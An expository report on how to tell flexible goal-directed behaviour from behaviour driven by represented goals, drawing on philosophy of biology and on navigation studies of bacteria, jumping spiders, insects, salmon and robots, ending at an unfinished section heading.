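# Goal-directed behaviour without represented goals: how to tell flexibility from representation

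## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that keeps tending towards one result when conditions change. A salmon returns from the sea to the stream where it hatched. A bacterium swims towards water with more oxygen. A cook who lacks an ingredient tries the shop, finds it shut and asks a neighbour. Most people would say that the cook has an intention that stands for the result. It is much less clear whether anything in the salmon or the bacterium stands for its result, and watching them succeed does not settle the question.

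*Functions in Mind* (Price, 2001), which tries to explain in biological terms how thoughts and wishes come to be about things, compares two navigation systems. One guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate. The other is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees follow the dance and then fly to the patch of flowers it indicates, which may change from day to day. Neither system can rely on a fixed set of movements. The wingbeats that carry a bee to one patch in still air would carry it somewhere else in a crosswind, and an animal swimming home meets currents and obstacles.

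Must either of them contain something that stands for its destination? Price thinks that the bee dance represents a goal and that the birthplace navigator doesn't need to represent one, because only the bees' destination varies. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, disagrees about the navigator: an animal with one lifelong destination could represent it too, if a single inner state can bring the animal home by different behaviours. Most of the cases that follow involve the contrast between a fixed-goal system, whose behaviour serves the same goal on every occasion, and a varying-goal system, whose behaviour serves different goals on different occasions. Some of the disagreement about these cases is real, and some arises because writers use the same words differently, so this section defines the terms first.

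### Outcomes, goals and functions

An outcome is a state of affairs that a behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not anything in the system stands for it. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour is directed at. Someone who walks to the station every morning tends to arrive there and to wear out their shoes. Both are outcomes, but only arriving is a goal.

This definition leaves open whether anything represents the goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes two traditions. The biologist Ernst Mayr called the salmon's homing goal-directed, with arrival at the natal stream as its goal, and reserved the term "purposive" for the behaviour of animals that act on a mental representation of their goal. In the study of animal cognition, "goal-directed" usually means that the behaviour results from such a representation. Under that usage, a salmon with a goal represents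 it by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate, so this report follows Mayr's broader usage.

A function is what a trait or behaviour is for, usually the effect that explains why natural selection kept it, an animal learned it or a designer put it there. The function of a door stop is to hold the door. Philosophers who explain mental content through functions mostly have selection in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a rival account, on which a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals. Anyone who holds this account has to identify the goals before the functions.

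Something can have a function without having a goal. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, since antlers do not do anything. A behaviour can have both, and the two may differ. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is a roughly constant level of light, as experiments with artificial lamps can show, while its function is a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely escape from predators. Either way, the goal differs from the function, since the plankton track light and would presumably do so even under a lamp that did nothing for their safety.

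The birthplace navigator's goal and the benefit are more closely connected, because arrival leads to mating and mating leads to offspring. Okasha adds that when the goal brings about the benefit in this way, calling one link in the chain *the* function is partly a matter of convention. Either choice does little harm, as long as the writer says which link they mean.

Behaviour is flexible if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and corrects for disturbances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel treated these as two separate marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, and illustrated both with the way the human body keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water. A household thermostat is a more familiar case, and it shows that a simple mechanism can achieve this much flexibility. It brings a room to the same temperature from a cold start or after somebody has left a window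 open. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a thermostat does this without predicting consequences or searching through possible actions for one that would work.

The vocabulary of control engineering does not help much in deciding whether a system represents its goal. The psychologist Cheng describes a foraging bee as following a series of place-finding servomechanisms, devices that act to close the gap between a present state and a target, and says that each contains a specification of the goal. A thermostat also contains one in that sense, in the setting of its dial. The question is whether containing a specification of a goal already amounts to representing it.

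### Descriptive and directive states

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list to introduce the two kinds of representation. The list is directive when the world is supposed to conform to it and descriptive when it is supposed to conform to the world. When a shopper uses the list to buy groceries, any mismatch is a fault in what was bought, and the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the bag. When someone later uses the same list, with nothing on it changed, to take stock of what was bought, a mismatch is a fault in the list, and the list is corrected.

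Ward widens the terms "descriptive" and "directive" so that they no longer presuppose representation. The wider sense is more useful for judging a doubtful case because it leaves open whether the state is a representation. A descriptive state is an inner state that carries information about how things are; perceptual states are the standard examples. A directive state is an inner state that shapes what the system does. Desires and intentions are directive states, and so is the firing of a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract.

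One state can be both descriptive and directive. A hen's food call brings her chicks to where she is standing, and it helps them only if there is food there, so Millikan reads it as both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". She reads the bee dance the same way, as concerning both where the nectar is and where to go. Showing that the dance carries accurate information about a place therefore supports only the descriptive half of the claim. Testing the directive half requires looking at what the bees that follow the dance do next and how they do it.

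### What "representation" adds to "cause"

Every directive state causes behaviour, but most causes of behaviour represent nothing. The heart's contractions normally circulate oxygen and nutrients round the body, yet Price remarks, in a passage Ward quotes, that it would be very odd to describe the heart as telling the blood to distribute them. Ward calls a directive state a trigger if it reliably causes one behaviour and represents nothing.

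A goal is represented when some inner state stands for it. A state that stands for an outcome can be satisfied or unsatisfied, which is different from working or being broken. A heart can fail at its function, but it doesn't stand for an outcome, so its failure isn't an unsatisfied state in this sense. A desire can go unfulfilled while everything in the person who has it works as it should. Millikan's examples include the desire that it rain tomorrow, which no amount of good functioning will bring about, and the desire to square the circle, which is impossible to fulfil. If the bee dance represents a location, then a bee that sets out in a gale and never arrives has an unsatisfied directive state, though both the bee and the dance may have worked properly.

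A proposed representation also has to help explain something. In a review of *Representation Reconsidered*, a book by the philosopher William Ramsey, Grush (2008) notes that we can almost always describe a system as representing things, but we never strictly need to, since we could in principle give a full account in other terms. The fact that such a description is possible is therefore not a reason to accept it, and we have to ask what it helps explain. It often helps explain error. For example, we can understand why a person walks confidently to the wrong house if we suppose they have a false belief about the address.

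A theory's usefulness alone does not justify calling the things it posits representations either. Ramsey imagines a theorist who announces a representational theory of disease but uses "representations" to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory explains illness well, but it does so by infection, and calling the viruses and bacteria representations adds nothing to the explanation.

### The job description challenge

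Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, gave this demand its usual name, the job description challenge. Meeting it requires saying how a physical state serves as a representation in the system that contains it. Biologists could look for genes because they had a fair idea of what a gene was supposed to do. Someone looking for representations in a brain needs a comparable idea of what a representation is supposed to do.

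The first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* illustrates the demand with a pump. If a biologist claims that some structure in an organism is a pump, but can explain how it pumps only by saying that it absorbs a certain chemical, the structure is more like a sponge. Similarly, anyone who claims that a state is a representation but can say only that it passes effects along has described a relay. Ramsey also separates this challenge from the question of how a representation gets its particular content, which people often confuse with it. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could understand that dependence completely without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, and that use is what makes the needle's position a representation.

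An account of representation can be too broad. The firing pin of a gun reliably links the trigger to the discharge, and the gunsmith put it there for that purpose, but no one supposes that it represents the pulling of the trigger. If the firing pin qualifies as a representation under an account, nearly everything will, and then we learn very little about an animal from the claim that it represents its goal.

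An account of representation can be too strict in two ways. Ramsey worries about accounts that assume an inner reader who understands the representation, because that understanding is what needs explaining. Ward's concern is a standard so high that it excludes states that are useful to regard as representations. The second problem is more pressing for animals, since a theory on which only a creature with language could represent a destination would rule out bees before anyone had studied them.

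Ramsey concluded that neuroscientists often speak of representations where they have found only causal relays. Sprevak (2011), in his *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, thinks Ramsey's question is good but his conclusion premature, because a state that looks like a relay when examined alone may still count as a representation if it helps explain how the whole agent succeeds. That seems right as a warning about method. A single cell that fires when an insect faces a certain way could be either, depending on what the rest of the brain does with the firing. Ward objects that Ramsey's examples of representation, such as maps, memories and compass needles, are nearly all descriptive, and an account built to fit them gives little help with directive states, whose function is to get something done. The challenge has to be restated for these states, so that it asks how representations differ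 from triggers.

### What depends on the answer

The first practical difference is in prediction. Suppose two delivery robots in a warehouse both reliably reach the loading bay. One turns left at a red marker and right at a blue one. The other stores the bay's location and steers by the difference between that location and its own position. While the warehouse stays the same, their delivery records may be identical. If somebody closes an aisle or sets the robots down in an unfamiliar corner, the first will still follow the nearest marker, while the second may find its way to the bay. The second may also fail, because a robot with the right destination stored can have poor sensors or no way of backing out of a dead end. A failed detour is therefore weak evidence that a system has no represented goal.

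The second difference is in how the goal can be changed. An engineer can send the second robot elsewhere by altering one entry, and everything else the robot can do then serves the new destination. To redirect the first, the engineer has to move the markers or rewrite the robot's responses to them. Ward sets a similar condition on directive representation, that small changes to the state should produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome. Bees appear to meet it, since a different dance sends them to a different place. It is unclear whether an animal that returns to its birthplace does. An experimenter might be able to send it to another shore by altering a single state, or its destination may depend on many separate responses to smells, slopes and currents, with no single thing to alter. But turning a thermostat's dial also changes the outcome through one state, and few people would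 want to base a claim about representation on that alone.

To judge a particular system, researchers should first establish that its behaviour is directed at an outcome, and identify that outcome. They should then try to explain the behaviour's flexibility without any state that stands for the goal, since a good explanation of that kind removes the main reason for supposing there is one. If some of the flexibility remains unexplained, they should ask Price's question, whether the goal changes from one occasion to the next, and Ward's question, whether one state can reach its outcome in different ways. To answer both, researchers look inside the system for activity that sets the current target, and run experiments that change the goal, or its value to the animal, to see whether the behaviour changes to suit. They should decide what to call the system last, and for some systems the accurate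 description will be that they are flexible and goal-directed, and that nobody has yet found anything in them that stands for the goal.

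## Showing that behaviour is directed at an outcome

Before asking whether an animal represents its goal, investigators should have some evidence that it has one. They usually get this evidence by choosing a candidate outcome, starting the animal from several places, disturbing it on the way, and checking whether it changes its behaviour so that the outcome still comes about.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) uses the easy case of a falcon hunting over a field. Wherever the falcon starts, it heads towards prey, and it changes course when the prey runs or an obstacle appears. A single swoop would be much weaker evidence that its behaviour is directed at catching prey. The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff compared a chicken pecking at grain with a fake chicken that makes the same movement. If the fake looked realistic enough, an observer might not be able to tell them apart from one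 peck. But if somebody moves the grain, only the real chicken pecks in the new place.

Sommerhoff called the underlying relation "directive correlation" and defined it by what would have happened in other circumstances. A falcon's turn is correlated in this way with its prey's turn if, for each turn the prey might have made, the falcon would have made the turn that leads to a catch. Counting successes is therefore not enough, because if the falcon always started from the same perch and the prey always ran the same way, a fixed routine would explain a hundred catches just as well.

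Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated, so the investigator needs some idea of what would have happened without compensation. For a fish swimming home across a current, a float released beside it gives a rough baseline. If the float ends up far down the coast and the fish does not, the fish has corrected for the current. If the float drifts to the same beach as the fish, the current was no obstacle, and the fish's arrival is poor evidence that its behaviour was directed at getting home.

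### Feedback from the goal

An early and influential account explains compensation by feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets aside what is inside a system and considers only how its output relates to its input. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of war work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had tried, with Julian Bigelow, to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the attempt led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between how things are and some target.

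"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the system stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that this definition was vague and used machines to make it more precise. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed at any final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but it can equally well be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo itself works.

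The torpedo uses negative feedback, meaning that the size of its present error controls what it does next. (Positive feedback, as when an amplifier adds part of its output to its input, does not correct errors.) Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour could be said to need negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point.

The words "at some time" matter when running a test, because a disturbance has to come at a stage when the system can still respond to it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eyes probably could not change the strike once it has begun. If an experimenter moved the frog in mid-strike, the snake would presumably miss, but the miss would not show that the snake had not aimed at the frog. Moving the frog before the strike would be a fairer test.

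Feedback can also make a system fail. If a machine steering towards a moving light turns too far, it may end up with a larger error on the other side. It then turns back harder, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. These patients can sit still without trouble, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Although the glass never arrives, each swing is a correction towards the mouth. The direction of these corrections is the best evidence that the movement is directed at the mouth, and an investigator who recorded only arrivals would miss it.

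### The marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel based his account of goal-directed behaviour on the two marks of flexible behaviour, plasticity and persistence, so that it would not depend on any particular mechanism. In his example, the kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when a person drinks or sweats.

But a marble in a bowl also has both marks. It settles at the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if pushed away. A pendulum in a gusty room behaves similarly. Nagel saw that almost every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed on these terms, which would make the concept useless.

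Nagel's remedy was a further condition, which he called orthogonality. The variables that govern the behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one could occur with any value of the others. The marble fails this condition because its distance from the bottom determines how gravity will pull it back. Nagel contrasted the marble with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The spread of the arms matches the engine's speed only because someone has connected the two. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any speed is compatible with any spread.

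This has proved very hard to state, though it sounds right. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers several versions. Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system excludes an ideal pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but admits one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and magnetism both bring the bob back. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood and not to each other.

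Nagel's later version required the forces that push a system off course to be independent of those that bring it back, except for any match between them that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the bowl brings about a match too. If somebody shatters the bowl, nothing returns the marble to the centre, just as nothing regulates the engine once the governor is off. Making the causes more complicated doesn't help either. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another and varying the length of the rubber band with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The result would be very complicated, but nobody would think it had a goal.

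Rosenblueth and colleagues had a simpler way to exclude the marble. They counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was "active", meaning that the system supplies the energy for its own output. A marble that rolls back after a push isn't active, because its energy came from the push. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the air supplies the energy. Their criterion would therefore wrongly exclude a bird that soared home on rising air.

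Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone. If a creature's organ of balance were a marble-like body in a bowl-like hollow, the physics would be the same, but the body's movement would help the creature stay upright, and it would be part of a goal-directed system. Value explains the difference between these two cases better than any of the conditions on forces does. But if goals depend on value, an investigator cannot establish a goal from movements alone and must also know what is good for the system or for whoever uses it. Plankton that track a lamp in a laboratory gain nothing by it, so Bedau would presumably have to say that their behaviour counts as goal-directed because it usually benefits them.

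The marble is a much bigger problem for defining goal-directedness than for studying animals. Gravity and the shape of the bowl predict everything it will do, including what happens if the bowl tips over, so no one is tempted to look for a goal. Researchers should check for this kind of explanation before crediting an animal with compensation. The float beside the fish is one such check.

### Several outcomes that fit the same behaviour

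Even a clear case of compensation leaves open which outcome the behaviour is directed at, because outcomes often occur together. The plankton in Larry Wright's example move up and down as daylight changes, which keeps the light around them roughly constant and probably also helps them avoid some predators. Wright could call the light level their goal because an experimenter can vary the light separately with a lamp. The general method is to list the outcomes that normally occur together, vary them separately, and see which one the behaviour follows.

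That method finds the variable the behaviour responds to, and it is debatable whether this is always the goal. Okasha describes light as the main cue for the plankton's movement. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, would call something like this a marker, a physical sign of what an action is meant to deal with. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. A fatty deposit in an uncut artery can carry the same sequence, and the platelets start a clot there too, which may block the artery.

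If we reasoned about platelets as Wright did about plankton, the goal of clotting would be to seal off whatever carries the sequence, and the clot in the uncut artery would be a success. For Hill and colleagues, the goal is to prevent dangerous loss of blood, so the clot is a mistake. No experiment on the platelets will decide between these descriptions, since both fit every response the platelets make. They differ in how much weight they give to what clotting is for. It is safest to report both the variable that the behaviour follows and the benefit it normally brings, and to say which one is meant by "goal".

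When a behaviour stops can also help show what it is directed at. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, of a bird of prey that regularly misses slightly and wounds its victims without killing them. Every trial ends in a wound, so if we simply counted outcomes, we would conclude that wounding was the goal. If the bird keeps striking an animal it has already wounded, that is a reason to think it was after something more. But an animal may stop in response to a sign that comes before the outcome its behaviour is directed at. Mammals stop eating partly because the stomach stretches, hours before the food has reached the tissues that need it, and it would be odd to infer that they eat in order to stretch their stomachs.

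Sometimes an animal's behaviour fits more than one possible goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch alone is consistent with the cat waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Releasing a mouse and seeing the cat pounce would not settle the question, because the cat would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, even if it had not been crouching there for cream. What an animal would do if offered something is evidence of what it likes, and only indirectly of what its current behaviour is for.

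### When the goal is missing

A salmon may swim back towards a stream that has dried up since it left. Okasha uses this case specifically against the feedback account, because a stream that no longer exists can't send the signals that would make the salmon's behaviour goal-directed. The salmon also can't reach the stream from any starting point or by any route, so on a strict reading its behaviour is neither plastic nor persistent with respect to arriving there. Yet it may be swimming just as it would have the year before, when it would have arrived.

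Past successes are quite good evidence that a salmon is heading for a stream that has stopped running, since others of its population reached the stream while it was running and this one is doing what they did. Scheffler thought that accounts based on observed behaviour had to rely on such successes. However, they are no help with a system that has always failed, such as a badly adjusted machine that overshoots its target every time.

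One could say instead that the salmon's goal is the stream because the salmon would reach it if it were there. Tugby thinks this is the best chance for an account based on behaviour, but raises problems for it. Suppose that Scheffler's cat is waiting for a mouse, but that its owner would offer it fish the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not catch a mouse if one came out, even though it is waiting for one. We could rule out this case by requiring the cat to stay in the same state of mind for long enough, but an obstacle outside the animal can prevent the outcome without changing the animal's state, as when strange shadows confuse a bird of prey each time it dives. If we also require that there be no obstacles, we have to say what an obstacle is. A full list would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition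 means only that the animal would succeed unless something stopped it.

Philosophers have had the same difficulty defining ordinary dispositions such as fragility. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, unless it had packing round it, among other exceptions. Tugby suggests that we stop trying to reduce goal-directedness to facts about what would happen. It may be a real property of some systems, perhaps a kind of disposition, that explains those facts. This would avoid the counterexamples without requiring any representation, but it doesn't explain what the property consists in.

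The endless list of possible obstacles matters less in an experiment. Someone testing a fish can remove the likely obstacles and see whether the fish does better. Each improvement is some evidence about where the fish was trying to go.

### Whether behaviour could ever be enough

Okasha thinks these failures have a common cause, which is that a system's behaviour is compatible with too many hypotheses about its goal. No behavioural definition has managed to do all three of excluding the marble, picking out a single goal, and allowing for goals that are missing or never reached. He also points out that a person may try something once, half-heartedly, and then give up or want something else. This is goal-directed behaviour if anything is, but it is less persistent than a thermostat's. He thinks we count it as goal-directed because it comes from an intention, not because of any pattern in the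 movements.

Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a natural kind only if they share some internal feature. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour, for example because the system compares the represented goal with its current state and acts on the difference. He is not confident that every case has such a state. A tadpole's development into a frog is a standard example of a goal-directed process, but including it might require saying that the tadpole's genes represent the adult frog. If the cases share no internal feature, Okasha thinks we should accept that they do not form a natural kind, and perhaps that observers group them together because they all look purposeful.

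This is a strong argument about what goal-directedness is, but a weaker one against using behaviour as evidence of it, as Okasha's own reply to Nagel shows. Ernst Mayr held that an inherited program guides every goal-directed process, and Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program. Okasha replies that Nagel confused what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. The same reply defends the behavioural test, because behaviour can be good evidence of goal-directedness even if goal-directedness does not consist in behaviour, just as a rash can be good evidence of measles even though measles does not consist in having a rash.

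We can also call behaviour goal-directed when nobody has found a representation, by distinguishing explicit from implicit goal-directedness. An explicitly goal-directed system represents its goal-state. Implicit goal-directedness is defined by cause and dynamics alone, and requires that the behaviour converge on a result despite changes that would otherwise have prevented it. The salmon could then be implicitly goal-directed whatever we later find in its brain. The implicit notion probably can't cover goals that the laws of nature make impossible to achieve, because no behaviour converges on them under any conditions. It is hard to see how a system could have such a goal without representing it.

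Hill and colleagues argue that we have to describe behaviour before explaining it, since we can't judge a proposed mechanism until we know what it is supposed to explain. Building the mechanism into the definition also risks using philosophy to settle a question that biologists should investigate. For example, researchers have considered both that birds might build nests by following simple rules and that they might need memory and learning. If we decided that only one of these could count as goal-directed, we would be drawing a conclusion about nest building without having studied it. Mayr's program has the same drawback for birdsong, which is genetically programmed in some species and learned in others.

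Hill and colleagues use the possibility of mistakes as their criterion, rather than a representation. An action can come too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or respond to the wrong thing. This rules out the marble, which can't roll to the bottom by mistake. It could also handle the case of the dried-up stream, if the salmon is following markers that used to lead to a good place to spawn. But a mistake is a departure from some standard, and Hill and colleagues base that standard on what living things must do to thrive in their environments. Like Bedau, they therefore rely on more than the animal's path.

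Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the idea that a goal is an attractor, a state towards which a system settles. They point out that if whatever state a system ends in is its goal, the system can never fail, and the main goal of every living thing is to die. So they treat goals as temporary attractors that disappear or change once the agent has reached them, and they consider the whole course of an action. The agent begins the action in relation to a goal, and adjusts it or tries other means when something gets in the way. When the action ends, success and failure have different consequences. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale looks in the fridge, then the pantry, then a shop, then a café, and stops when they find it. Barandiaran and Rama hold that none of this requires an explicit code for the goal.

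They also consider attractors that an agent can't reach. Two examples are a bird that migrates to a breeding ground where a changed climate no longer lets it breed, and a musician who trains for a concert hall that has since been demolished. Neither quite settles the case of the salmon. The bird can still reach its breeding ground, even though it can't breed there. The musician can think about the missing hall, as a defender of represented goals would expect. Showing that an attractor can persist without its target and without a representation would require an animal that heads for a place that no longer exists, and an account of the mechanism that keeps it heading there.

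### What an investigator may conclude

Behaviour can pass such a test to a greater or lesser degree. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, defer the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and propose quantitative measures. Investigators who don't use those measures can still report the range of starting points, the size of the disturbances and how often the animal compensated. Suppose that a fish reaches the same bay from ten release points, against currents that carry a float well past it. The investigator can reasonably call arrival in the bay a goal, and predict that the fish will get there from an eleventh point in the same waters. These results give no grounds for predicting what the fish would do in another sea, or if the bay were gone.

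They also don't yet show how the fish does it. The Watt governor and the homing torpedo pass the test, and so would a fish that followed a chain of smells without any internal representation of the bay. An undated call for research from the John Templeton Foundation compares a moth that circles towards a lamp by fixed rules with a cat whose motivation specifies the mouse but not how to catch it. One of its questions for applicants is whether any test could tell these two kinds of behaviour apart.

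*Portia*, a spider that hunts other animals, makes detours round obstacles to reach its prey, losing sight of the prey on the way. It appears to scan the ground before it sets out, as if it were planning a route. Okasha, drawing on work by the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports that experiments point to a simpler explanation, in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. The detours were directed at the prey, as observers said, but they were not enough to show that the spider had a plan.

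## Explaining flexible navigation without a state for the goal

When any animal's behaviour is directed at an outcome, investigators can look for a mechanism that needs no state for the goal, like *Portia*'s response to horizontal lines. Finding one does not prove that the animal has no represented goal, because its brain may contain more than the task requires.

The simplest of these mechanisms keep only a trace of the last few seconds. Others rely on a longer memory, and the content of that memory matters. Remembering how far it has walked is different from remembering a destination, although an animal may be able to get home with either.

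### Climbing a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, staying in about the same place but turning to face another way. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives mean times of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 second for a tumble when no chemical is attracting the cell. These times vary with the conditions. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, which followed 2,551 cells of the strain first tracked in 1972, found characteristic times of 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles.

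A bacterium can find food in this way without steering towards it. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) explains that the cell senses a gradient by comparing concentrations over a short time. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the cell tends to run longer before it tumbles. Berg and Brown discovered this from the 1972 tracks. They also found that runs down the gradient lasted about as long as runs in water with no gradient, which suggested that the cells might ignore a falling concentration. The model in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* reproduces both findings without separate mechanisms for runs up and down the gradient.

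A small difference in run length is enough to move a bacterium up a gradient. According to *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, earlier studies of many cells found that runs up a gradient lasted about one and a half times as long as runs down it. Suppose a cell moves back and forth along a line at 30 micrometres a second, running for 1.5 seconds when it happens to face up the gradient and for 1 second when it faces down. Each pair of runs takes it 45 micrometres up and 30 back. With a tumble of 0.1 second after each run, it gains 15 micrometres every 2.7 seconds, or about 2 centimetres in an hour. Real cells swim in three dimensions and make slower progress. The bias may not be visible in a single cell over a short time, since some of the 23 *Salmonella* cells in the same study showed no difference between their runs up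 and down.

This behaviour is flexible in the relevant sense, because the cell tends to end up where the chemical is more concentrated, wherever it starts and whichever way a current turns it. Okasha notes that Ernst Mayr counted a bacterium's movement towards oxygen as goal-directed, and on the broad usage it is. But nothing in the mechanism corresponds to the place where the cell will end up, or to a concentration that would be high enough. The cell keeps only a record of the recent past, which is a descriptive state. A stored direction would not help it much, because the random jostling of water molecules can turn a running cell by as much as 90 degrees in 10 seconds.

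The explanation also predicts how the bacterium will fail. It should stay at a minor peak even if a richer one lies beyond a stretch of poorer water, and it should wander at random if the gradient disappears. A person playing a guessing game has the same limits. Lande, in *O Ant, Where Art Thou?*, recalls a Passover when the adults hid a piece of matzo and called out "warm" or "cold" as the children searched. One child eventually found it behind the sofa, although none of the children had known where it was.

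### Portia's detours

The horizontal-line rule explains well how *Portia* keeps to a path after setting out, but it is less clear that it explains how the spider chooses a path. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an earlier detour experiment in which prey lay in one of two trays that a spider could reach only along bent metal rods. The spider climbed down from a pedestal and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even if this meant moving away from the prey at first.

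The biologists Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson later designed experiments specifically to look for planning. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes one in which the spider began on top of a tower from which it could see two walkways. One led to lures made from prey spiders and the other to dead leaves of about the same size. The tower and walkways stood on a platform in a shallow pan of water. *Portia* avoids getting wet, so the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from the lures before it could approach them. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports results for fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders in this kind of apparatus. At the foot of the tower, the spiders could neither see nor smell the prey, yet the great majority took the correct walkway, and the result was statistically significant for every species.

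A rule that uses only what the spider can see at each moment does not explain this choice. The spider must have kept some information from its time on the tower, though not necessarily a memory of where the prey was. While climbing down, the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path. Perhaps a spider on the tower follows horizontal features with its eyes until it finds the ones that connect with the prey, and then remembers only where they begin. The simple visual rule would then be compatible with the evidence of planning. The rule would guide the spider's eyes, and the memory, which would represent a place on the way to the prey, would guide its first steps.

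An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by blocking the correct walkway once the spider has left the tower and opening another to the same prey. A spider that remembered where the prey was might take the new walkway, whereas one that remembered only the start of the first walkway would have no reason to. Failure to take it would prove little, because the spider might not recognise that the new walkway leads to the prey.

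Some researchers object to treating the simplest explanation as correct until someone refutes it. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that the starting hypothesis should take account of what biologists already know about the animal. Jumping spiders have excellent vision, and they and wolf spiders have the largest brain regions for learning and memory among the arachnids. *Portia* hunts prey that behave in many different ways. When it attacks one web-building spider, it waits to cross the web until its victim is busy wrapping an insect. Complex cognition might be the more reasonable starting hypothesis for such an animal. This is a fair objection to assuming a simple rule, but simple rules are still worth testing early because they make definite predictions. The horizontal-line rule was useful partly because it showed what the tower experiment needed to rule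 out.

### Heading for a remembered view

Many insects find their way by comparing what they see with what they have seen before. Collett, Chittka and Collett (2013), in *Spatial Memory in Insect Navigation*, distinguish two ways they do this. One is alignment matching, in which an ant on a familiar route turns its body until the scene best fits a view it stored on an earlier trip, then walks forward. Wood ants in a laboratory made the comparison about every three seconds. Between comparisons they drifted up to 70 degrees off course, then corrected with a quick turn.

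Alignment matching can take an ant home without any stored information about home. Each view gives it a direction, and walking in that direction brings it to where the next view applies. When researchers caught an ant that had nearly reached its nest and put it back on its homeward route, it set off along the route again without hesitating, as though it had not just made the journey. A chain of triggers like this would produce that behaviour, but it should fail away from the route, where the ant has no suitable views.

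Positional matching works over a wider area. The insect stores a view at the goal itself, and the difference between that view and its current one gives it a direction to move in. A hoverfly can use this method to return to its favourite spot in mid-air after chasing a possible mate. The method works even from places the insect has never visited, if enough of the surroundings visible there are also visible from the goal. In one experiment, ants that researchers had confined to a small circle round the nest headed roughly towards the nest from unfamiliar places outside the circle. After researchers moved a hive to a new area, a honeybee needed only one flight to learn to return from 100 to 200 metres away.

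In positional matching, an insect stores a view of how things look at the goal and moves so as to make its present view match. It does not need a record of where the goal is, but the stored view still specifies a target, so this is not quite an explanation without a state for the goal. The stored view does not settle whether the insect represents its goal, since a thermostat's dial also specifies a target, but it does make "it only matches views" a weaker denial of representation than it may sound.

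A view can also provide information about location. The robot in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* learns to estimate the direction and distance of home from what it sees, using its own record of its movements as training data. It slows down as it gets closer, which it could not do if its views gave it only a direction. Someone watching it come home might have trouble telling it from a robot that used a simpler comparison, unless they looked at its speed.

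### Finding the way by the structure of the surroundings

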